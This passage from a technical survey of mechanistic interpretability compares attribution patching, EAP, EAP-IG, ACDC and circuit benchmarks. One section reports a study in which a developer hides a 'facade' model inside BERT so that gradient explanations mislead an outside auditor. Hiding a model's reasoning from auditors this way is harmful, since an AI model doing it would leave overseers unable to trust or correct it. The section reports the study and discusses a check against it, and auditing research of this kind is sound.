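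Two papers from 2021 questioned how much these tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights, but pointed out that the outcome depends on how one draws the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued that it also depends on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, a map that reflects the network's reasoning and a map that only traces edges can look alike. It therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

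Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that a gradient attribution is accurate. Randomising the weights changes the slope of a saturated softmax, so the slope passes the test, but it can still underestimate the effect of an activation patch by a factor of 45.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. In the 2025 paper, a probe was trained on the vectors that a BERT model with random weights produced for 300 film-review sentences, and it predicted the reviewers' sentiment better than chance. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network's result differs from the copy's. Other controls randomise only one block or use a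 partly trained checkpoint, to test for different possible sources of the result.

Patching needs this control as much as gradients do, because circuit searches and other causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks in studies the paper cites. A patch in a random network still measures a real effect in that network, but the effect isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.

### Gradients that a developer has manipulated

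*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is possible to change a model's gradients while barely changing its predictions. A function of one variable illustrates why. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to $f(x) = x$ never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it raises the slope at zero from 1 to 11.

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer, which they call a facade model, to have a large gradient on the first word of the input and to give every answer the same probability. They then merged it with a fine-tuned BERT by adding the two models' outputs. To hide the facade, they combined both models' weights into larger matrices, which gave the merged model the size and format of an ordinary, larger BERT. The merged model made the same prediction as the original BERT on 99% of sentiment examples and 98% of natural language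 inference examples, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, in percent.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
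| Profession from biography | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The gradient score here is gradient times input. Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate because their scores must add up to a change in output that the facade barely affects. But when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentiment examples and 5.6% of inference examples.

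The attack assumes a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor. In the biography task, for instance, the developer could hide that a classifier relied on gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for misleading gradients, so the experiment doesn't suggest that gradients are usually this misleading. It does show that a model's predictions constrain its gradients very little. Actually replacing words is a natural check, because swapping the first word should hardly change the output if the facade contributes almost nothing to it.

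### Circuits from resampled prompts and altered settings

Results can be unstable even for a model that was not designed to mislead. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores, and the circuits built from them, change when a researcher repeats the search. They first used exact patching on every edge in the smallest GPT-2. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean, so the gradient approximation added variation.

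A researcher can estimate an average even when results vary between prompts. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. But selecting a circuit means keeping or dropping each edge based on its average, so a small error can add or remove any edge close to the cut-off. Using more prompts also doesn't correct an approximation that is consistently too high or too low.

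To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling prompts with replacement, then compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, or about 89% shared edges, and 0.790 with newly generated datasets.

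Resampling gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because it is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset and should therefore produce similar variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges, but this doesn't explain why new prompts would disturb the edges less than resampling the old ones. The paraphrasing average also omits subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks. The 0.561 is therefore better read as a warning than as a precise estimate of sampling error.

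Changing the settings had a larger effect. Two versions of EAP-IG differed in how they combined scores over prompts and in the replacement activations they used. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the task of completing a later year. The circuits shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086) but were almost equally faithful, with predictions that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

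On the indirect object task, the overlap fell to 0.071, with only one edge shared between circuits of 6 and 9 edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour, and the low overlap is not a conflict between rival explanations. The results for subject–verb agreement were more stable, with overlaps of at least 0.53 with the median circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They caution that low overlap may come from sampling noise or from several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, and that the index gives equal weight to minor and crucial edges. A circuit could have a stable core even if the edges around it change. They measured exact patching on only two tasks in GPT-2, but the results show that a component's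 "true effect" is an average over a particular set of prompts.

### How the corruption and the metric change the location

How a researcher corrupts the prompt affects the result, as does the choice of prompts. Zhang and Nanda showed this with a well-known finding about factual recall. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. They concluded that models recall facts mainly in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

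Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", there was no clear peak there. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

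Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. With noise and windows of five layers, the joint effect was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone, so such a peak reflects the whole window and shouldn't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

The metric affected which token seemed important. The table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

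| Corruption | Probability of the correct answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A researcher who replaced the subject and measured probability would conclude that the last token dominates, but the middle tokens matter more when the researcher uses noise and measures the logit difference instead.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise to embeddings disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove, because the model never encountered such embeddings in training. They found some evidence for this in the indirect object circuit of the smallest GPT-2, where heads called name movers attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts these heads put an average weight of 0.58 on that name, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that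 steer the name movers away from the repeated name recovered the full logit difference after a token replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

They also recommend logit difference over probability, because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. After the corruption in their main test, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head that opposes the correct name scored −0.022 on probability, which fell short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. The logit difference detected the same head easily.

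The choice of words to corrupt had a similar effect. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three name movers, while corrupting the first two names in the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique.

Any of these choices can make an accurate gradient estimate look wrong. If one researcher uses the logit difference for attribution patching and another uses probability for activation patching, their rankings may differ even if the linear approximation is perfect. An approximation that closely matches noise-based patching will also reproduce that method's peak at layer 16.

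### Redundant parts and self-repair

In an OR gate, noising makes redundant components look unimportant, and so does attribution patching from the clean prompt. Let $m = a + b - ab$, which is 1 if either $a$ or $b$ is 1, and let both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ alone changes nothing, and attribution patching correctly predicts this because the slope at the clean prompt is $1 - b = 0$. At the corrupted prompt the slope is 1, and both methods correctly show that restoring $a$ restores the output. With $m = ab$, which needs both inputs, corrupting $a$ alone changes the output, but restoring $a$ alone does not. The gradient estimate is exact in all four cases, including the two where patching $a$ has no effect even though $a$ matters.

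Heimersheim and Nanda observe that backup heads in real transformers behave much like the first function. These heads contribute little in a normal run but take over when an experimenter disables the head that usually performs the task. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it at once, using prompts that vary all of the circuit's supposed variables, and checking that the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient, though it may not be the smallest.

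McGrath and colleagues measured such compensation, which they call the Hydra effect, in their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit before and after the replacement. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less.

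In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the disabled layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected of causing backup behaviour.

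With 70% compensation, a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit in a normal run has a total effect of 0.3 when patched. If the later layers respond in proportion to the change, the gradient already includes their response, and attribution patching also gives 0.3. If they respond only after the activation has lost half its value, the gradient on the clean prompt doesn't include their response, and attribution patching gives 1.0. That estimate is more than three times too high when judged against patching, though it correctly describes the layer's contribution to the normal run. McGrath and colleagues' straight line describes a relationship across prompts, so it doesn't show how compensation grows as a single activation changes.

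*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody intervenes. The study compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are equally long, each layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and began to appear by the 21% mark.

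To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size, and the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with it. They then computed the next layer's Jacobian $J$ and took the eigenvectors of its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. Among the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly, many had eigenvalues near −1 and a smaller group had eigenvalues near 0.5. A change of size 1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of −1 causes a response of −1 along that direction, so the two cancel. The response may also have components in other directions, because an eigenvector of the symmetric part isn't generally an eigenvector of $J$ itself.

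A gradient approximates a nearly linear response well, so gradients and patching should both give low scores to content that the next layer erases. A direct-effect score would overstate that content's importance. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used for many of the standard patching results, so those results may understate how common this cancellation is in newer models.

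### Patching a direction inside a component

Some researchers look for variables in single directions of a component's activation space. They project the activations from both prompts onto a direction $v$ of length 1 and copy only that projection:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as if the patched direction encoded a variable, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first hidden unit is disconnected from the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

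When the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. The patch appears to have located the variable, although it did not change the third unit. It activated the dormant unit using the variation in the disconnected one.

Attribution patching gives different answers here, depending on which change is multiplied by the gradient, $(0, 2, 1)$. Multiplying by the directional patch's change, $(2, 2, 0)$, gives 4, the exact effect of the misleading patch. Multiplying unit by unit by the ordinary difference between the prompts, $(4, 0, 4)$, gives 0, 0 and 4, which attributes the whole effect to the third unit. The error in the first answer comes from the choice of direction, and neither a perfect gradient nor a real patch would reveal it.

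Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched, to look for the order of the two names in the indirect object task. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed:

| Patch | Preference removed | Predictions changed to the other name |
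|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found the gradient direction without a search, by differentiating the name movers' attention scores with respect to the residual stream after layer 8. This works well because the path from the stream to those scores is nearly linear. The gradient direction kept almost all its effect in the control, while the trained direction in the MLP lost most of its effect.

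Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider changing 4.2% of predictions a failure to find any structure, given that GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended the finer measure by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components with effects of this size could together change the prediction.

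Wu and colleagues also argue that the control rejects good directions. In the toy network, they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, only 20% of the original effect. That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' control patches the whole line along which the vector lies, so it rescales the vector to length 1. The output is then 5 again, although the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under this control, because the toy output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. The toy network therefore can't show whether the control separates good directions from bad ones.

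It is harder to dismiss the result for the whole MLP. Replacing all of its activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the trained direction has its effect only when the rest of the layer keeps values that don't match it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components. Under either reading, a researcher who finds a direction by optimisation should also patch the whole component. If that has no effect, the direction doesn't explain the model's normal behaviour.

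### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also help identify where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this by predicting edit success from the layer alone, then adding the tracing effect as a second predictor. Across several editing problems and methods, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number that tracing restores, made little difference.

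Tracing and editing were most strongly related in a variant of the problem where the edited model receives the same noisy subject that tracing uses. In that variant, tracing explained about 3% of the variance for edits made by fine-tuning, compared with about 1.5% in other experiments. Even under these closely matched conditions, the best layer for an edit was mostly unrelated to the layer that tracing identified.

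This doesn't prove that tracing locates facts incorrectly, because an edit can override a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching an MLP along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple change to the MLP's weight matrix that is common in fact editing. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant direction, whether or not the layer holds the fact. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the model normally retrieves it there. A gradient method that reproduced causal tracing perfectly would be no better than tracing at choosing a layer to edit.

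## Benchmarks: recovering the paths that carry information

To find the route that a signal takes, researchers intervene on the edges between components, because a list of important components doesn't show how they are connected. Nobody has a complete list of the paths that a trained language model uses, so each benchmark checks the results against a different substitute. The choice of substitute often determines which method scores best.

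### Testing edges by intervention

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes what one component receives from another. To test the edge from $u$ to $v$, the experimenter runs the clean prompt but, at the input of $v$ only, replaces $u$'s clean output with its corrupted output. Every other component that reads $u$ still receives the clean output. Suppose $u$ adds 1 to the logit difference directly and 3 through $v$. Corrupting $u$ everywhere lowers it by 4, while corrupting only the edge to $v$ lowers it by 3.

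Despite the name, this usually tests many paths at once, like the edge scores described earlier. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) note that such techniques remove a set of paths that share certain edges. An experimenter can narrow the set by holding later components at their clean values, but there are far too many paths to test them all. In practice, researchers first find the heads that directly affect the output, then look for the heads that feed those.

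Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and permanently removes the edge if the metric stays within a chosen tolerance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, calls this greedy pruning.

Permanent removal lets ACDC handle some redundancy that separate tests miss. In the earlier OR gate, corrupting either input alone does not change the output, so separate tests miss both. ACDC removes the first input it tests, finds that the output now depends on the second, and keeps the second. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only one of the two routes, and which one it contains depends on the order of testing.

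Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in the smallest GPT-2, and ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. With one test per edge, the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs far less computation because it scores every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

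### Recovering circuits that people had found

Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. Two were the indirect object task and the year task ("Greater-Than") in the smallest GPT-2. The third was completing docstrings, the descriptions attached to Python functions, in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. They treated these circuits as the correct answer and measured how well each method separated the circuits' edges from all other edges.

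A looser threshold includes more edges of the known circuit but also more edges from outside it. An ROC curve plots the share of circuit edges included against the share of other edges included, and the area under the curve is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP also had a larger average area than ACDC, although it takes less compute and only approximates the interventions that ACDC performs.

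It did so with inaccurate scores. On the docstring task, the attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues fitted a line predicting patching scores from attribution scores, found a slope of 0.531, and concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope doesn't support that conclusion, because the weak correlation lowers the slope whichever score is used as the predictor. In ordinary least squares, the slopes of the two regressions multiply to $R^2$, so predicting attribution scores from patching scores would give a slope of $0.27/0.531 \approx 0.51$. By the same reasoning, that slope would mean that patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

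Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for individual edges. When they gradually moved the worst outliers from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric curved away from its initial tangent. These edges all started at the embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

Poor estimates can still recover a circuit well, partly because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. For example, four edges might have true effects of 0.9, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.005 and estimates of 0.3, 2.0, 0.02 and 0, with only the first two edges belonging to the circuit. The estimates explain only 13% of the variance in the true effects, but any threshold between 0.02 and 0.3 separates the circuit perfectly. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

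The target circuits may explain the rest. People find these circuits using their own choices of prompts and thresholds, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the results are imperfect. A method could therefore lose points for finding a real edge that the original researchers missed. The comparison with ACDC also can't show that approximate effects are better than exact ones, because the two methods also select edges differently. ACDC prunes edges one after another, while EAP ranks them all in a single step.

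Measuring exact effects still helped after EAP had shortened the list of edges. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that remained after EAP, and the combination recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone. Zhang and Wang found that accuracy matters most near the cut-off. Their Hessian correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2% on the year task in GPT-2.

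Researchers still test methods by how well they recover circuits that humans found. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask over the network's components, beat its baselines on the indirect object task but scored below ACDC on the year task. This kind of score measures how closely a method reproduces an earlier researcher's account. It can't settle whether the method or the account is right when they differ, and it can't be computed for behaviours that nobody has explained yet.

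### Running the circuit on its own

Hanna and colleagues replaced the comparison with a test that needs no known answer. They keep the edges of a proposed circuit, feed corrupted values through all the others, and check whether the model still performs the task. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 otherwise, component $v$ receives

$$\sum_u \big[\,i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z_u'\,\big]$$

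Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, which earlier corrupted edges may have altered, and $z_u'$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt, and 1 if it matches the full model on the clean prompt.

High overlap doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. If a signal must pass through four edges in a row, a circuit with three of them has 75% of the right edges and recovers nothing. Conversely, if the model has two redundant routes, a circuit with only one of them can be fully faithful while missing half of the edges. On the indirect object task, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the human-found circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On the year task,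 the corresponding circuit reached 51%.

Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the difference between the two outputs from EAP but averages the gradient over $K$ blends of the clean and corrupted embeddings:

$$s(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and $z_v$ is the input of $v$. The paper uses five steps, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP, regardless of the number of edges. To build a circuit, the search starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the current circuit. This prevents it from choosing edges whose effects can't reach the output.

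Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP in faithfulness on all six. Its lead was about 0.1 for small circuits on the year task, and at least 0.2 at every size on naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the model needs for this task. Those with 100 and 200 edges were empty once the disconnected parts were removed.

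Circuits built from exact patching scores were not always the most faithful. On the indirect object task, their faithfulness quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 with the logit difference as the metric. But on a task where the model names a word's category (diamonds are gems), EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact patching didn't. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have succeeded by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. Omitting two components with opposite effects can leave faithfulness at 1, so a faithful circuit may be incomplete.

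EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from ranking the top 50 or so edges more accurately, and those edges matter most for a small circuit. Across all edges, its ranking agreed less well with that of exact patching than EAP's did, although its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact scores (above 0.8 on every task).

Faithfulness can also test whether two tasks share a mechanism. The circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on capitals, while the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. An overlap score can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

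Other experiments favour ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. ACDC may find smaller circuits because it tests each edge in the already pruned network, although the study mainly examined how circuits vary with the input. Méloux and colleagues showed that EAP-IG circuits also change when researchers resample the prompts.

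### Saturation along the path

Averaging gradients helps with saturation only if some of the steps land where the function is steep. In the earlier example, a patch moved an attention score from 6 to −6. The attention weight changed by 0.995, but the gradient at either end gave an estimate of 0.030. If the score moves in a straight line, five steps of EAP-IG give 0.984. If it moves from 20 to −20 instead, they give 0.28, because the nearest steps fall at 4 and −4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

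Lin Zhang and colleagues introduced EAP-GP in 2025 to address this. It replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that depends on the gradients, which is intended to reduce the number of steps in flat regions. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that make circuits more faithful. *CircuitKIT* includes it but recommends EAP-IG as the default.

Hanna and colleagues tested a baseline that averages just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. The two-gradient average would still predict 0.030 in the example above, so its success suggests that most edges that mattered in these tasks were not saturated at both ends. A more elaborate path would therefore correct little on such tasks.

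### Circuits fixed by training

InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, provides target circuits that don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trained network. Its designers first write a circuit and assign each step to a component of the transformer. During training, they patch those components and require the output to change as the circuit predicts. They also patch the remaining components and penalise any effect on the output. The weights are still learned by gradient descent, but the designers know which components the network uses.

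A method that includes an edge from outside the circuit is then simply wrong, which is something that neither human-found circuits nor faithfulness can establish. Arad and colleagues report InterpBench scores next to results on real language models, and the two tests rank the methods differently:

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | Distance from full model, GPT-2 names (lower is better) |
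|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

EAP with average activations as the replacement did well on InterpBench, but it did worse than EAP with a corrupted prompt in all eleven settings with real language models. One reason is that the faithfulness test replaces the excluded edges with values from a corrupted prompt, which favours scores computed for the same replacement. EAP-IG as Hanna and colleagues proposed it scored slightly below plain EAP on InterpBench, although its circuits in real models are often more faithful than plain EAP's.

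The training that gives InterpBench networks a known circuit also makes them unusual. It suppresses every effect from outside the circuit, which leaves little room for backup heads or for layers that erase each other's output. These are the features of real models that cause the most trouble for gradients, so a poor score on InterpBench is strong evidence against a method, while a good score is weaker evidence in its favour.

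### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The largest comparison so far is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It covers four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It includes only model-task pairs in which the model answers at least 75% of questions correctly. Researchers submit either a circuit or a score for every edge, and the organisers measure faithfulness on private prompts.

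MIB evaluates circuits at a range of sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, and summarises the resulting faithfulness curve with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It measures how closely the circuits match the full model's behaviour, and lower is better. A method whose circuits always match the full model has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits always favour the right answer twice as strongly as the full model does, the CPR is 2 and the CMD is 1.

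These are some of the CPR scores that Arad and colleagues report for the models small enough for exact edge patching:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
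| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

EAP-IG beat EAP on CPR in all eleven settings, but on CMD it was better in four, equal in four and worse in three. It also beat exact patching in two of those three. That would be impossible if the exact effect of each edge determined the best circuit, so some of the difference must come from how edges act together.

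Scores for whole components did much worse. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a random order gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the curve must reach 1 when the circuit contains everything. Attribution patching of components scored between 0.26 and 0.30 in seven of the eleven settings. Including a component brings in all its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up a small budget. But component scores did better than EAP on multiple choice in Llama, reaching 1.69 compared with 1.00.

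The CPR and CMD results must come from different circuits. A CPR of 1.85 means the curve's average distance from 1 is at least 0.85, yet EAP-IG's CMD on that task is 0.03. Presumably the CPR circuits keep the edges with the highest positive scores, while the CMD circuits rank edges by absolute value and so also keep edges that push the model away from the right answer. The same attribution scores can therefore produce two circuits that behave very differently.

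### Later results and what the measures reward

Three teams entered new methods for circuits in a 2025 competition based on MIB, and most of the gains came from changes to the steps around the gradient calculation. The hybrid ensemble in the table averages three versions of EAP with a learned mask. Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but dropped edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the data, then chose a fixed proportion of positive edges. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, including 0.01 on the name task in Qwen. But on multiple choice in Llama, the same method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

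The third team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, alters the messages along one path so that only that path's contribution changes. It addresses most directly the question of which path carries the information. It did very well on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but on the same task in Qwen its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

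In September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, ranked first on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one score per edge. Each training step draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring edges, blends the rest towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because every size uses the same scores, the smaller circuits lie inside the larger ones. The component rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from those of Matryoshka Attribution mainly for MLPs and much less for attention heads.

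A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer, on average, 5.6 times as strongly as the model they are meant to explain does. They capture what supports the answer very well but leave out much of what opposes it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the method's released circuits at the level of components and found that the result reverses under CMD. Over twelve settings, the released circuits have an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner, the paper's own method.

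Both papers also criticise the linear scale for circuit size, on which half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 2% onwards, its CMD would be only about 0.014. This is as good as most of the best scores on MIB, although Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of 1 to 2%. A small CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a circuit small enough to study.

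Vaidyanathan and colleagues put the size on a logarithmic scale and cap the score at 1, so that overshooting earns nothing. They also add two tests that faithfulness leaves out. The first corrupts the circuit instead of everything else, to see whether the model needs it. The second subtracts the average damage that this causes to other tasks, to see whether the circuit is specific. They applied all three tests to attention heads in three models on five tasks, ranking heads by signed score:

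| Method | Faithfulness | Loss when corrupted | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Here exact patching beat both gradient methods, and EAP beat EAP-IG. The reversal may be due to scoring heads instead of edges, but the last column suggests another weakness. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's top heads overlapped more across tasks than exact patching's did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.28 compared with 0.12. Many of these heads probably do general work that several tasks need. Corrupting them stops the model from performing the task, but doesn't identify a mechanism specific to that task.

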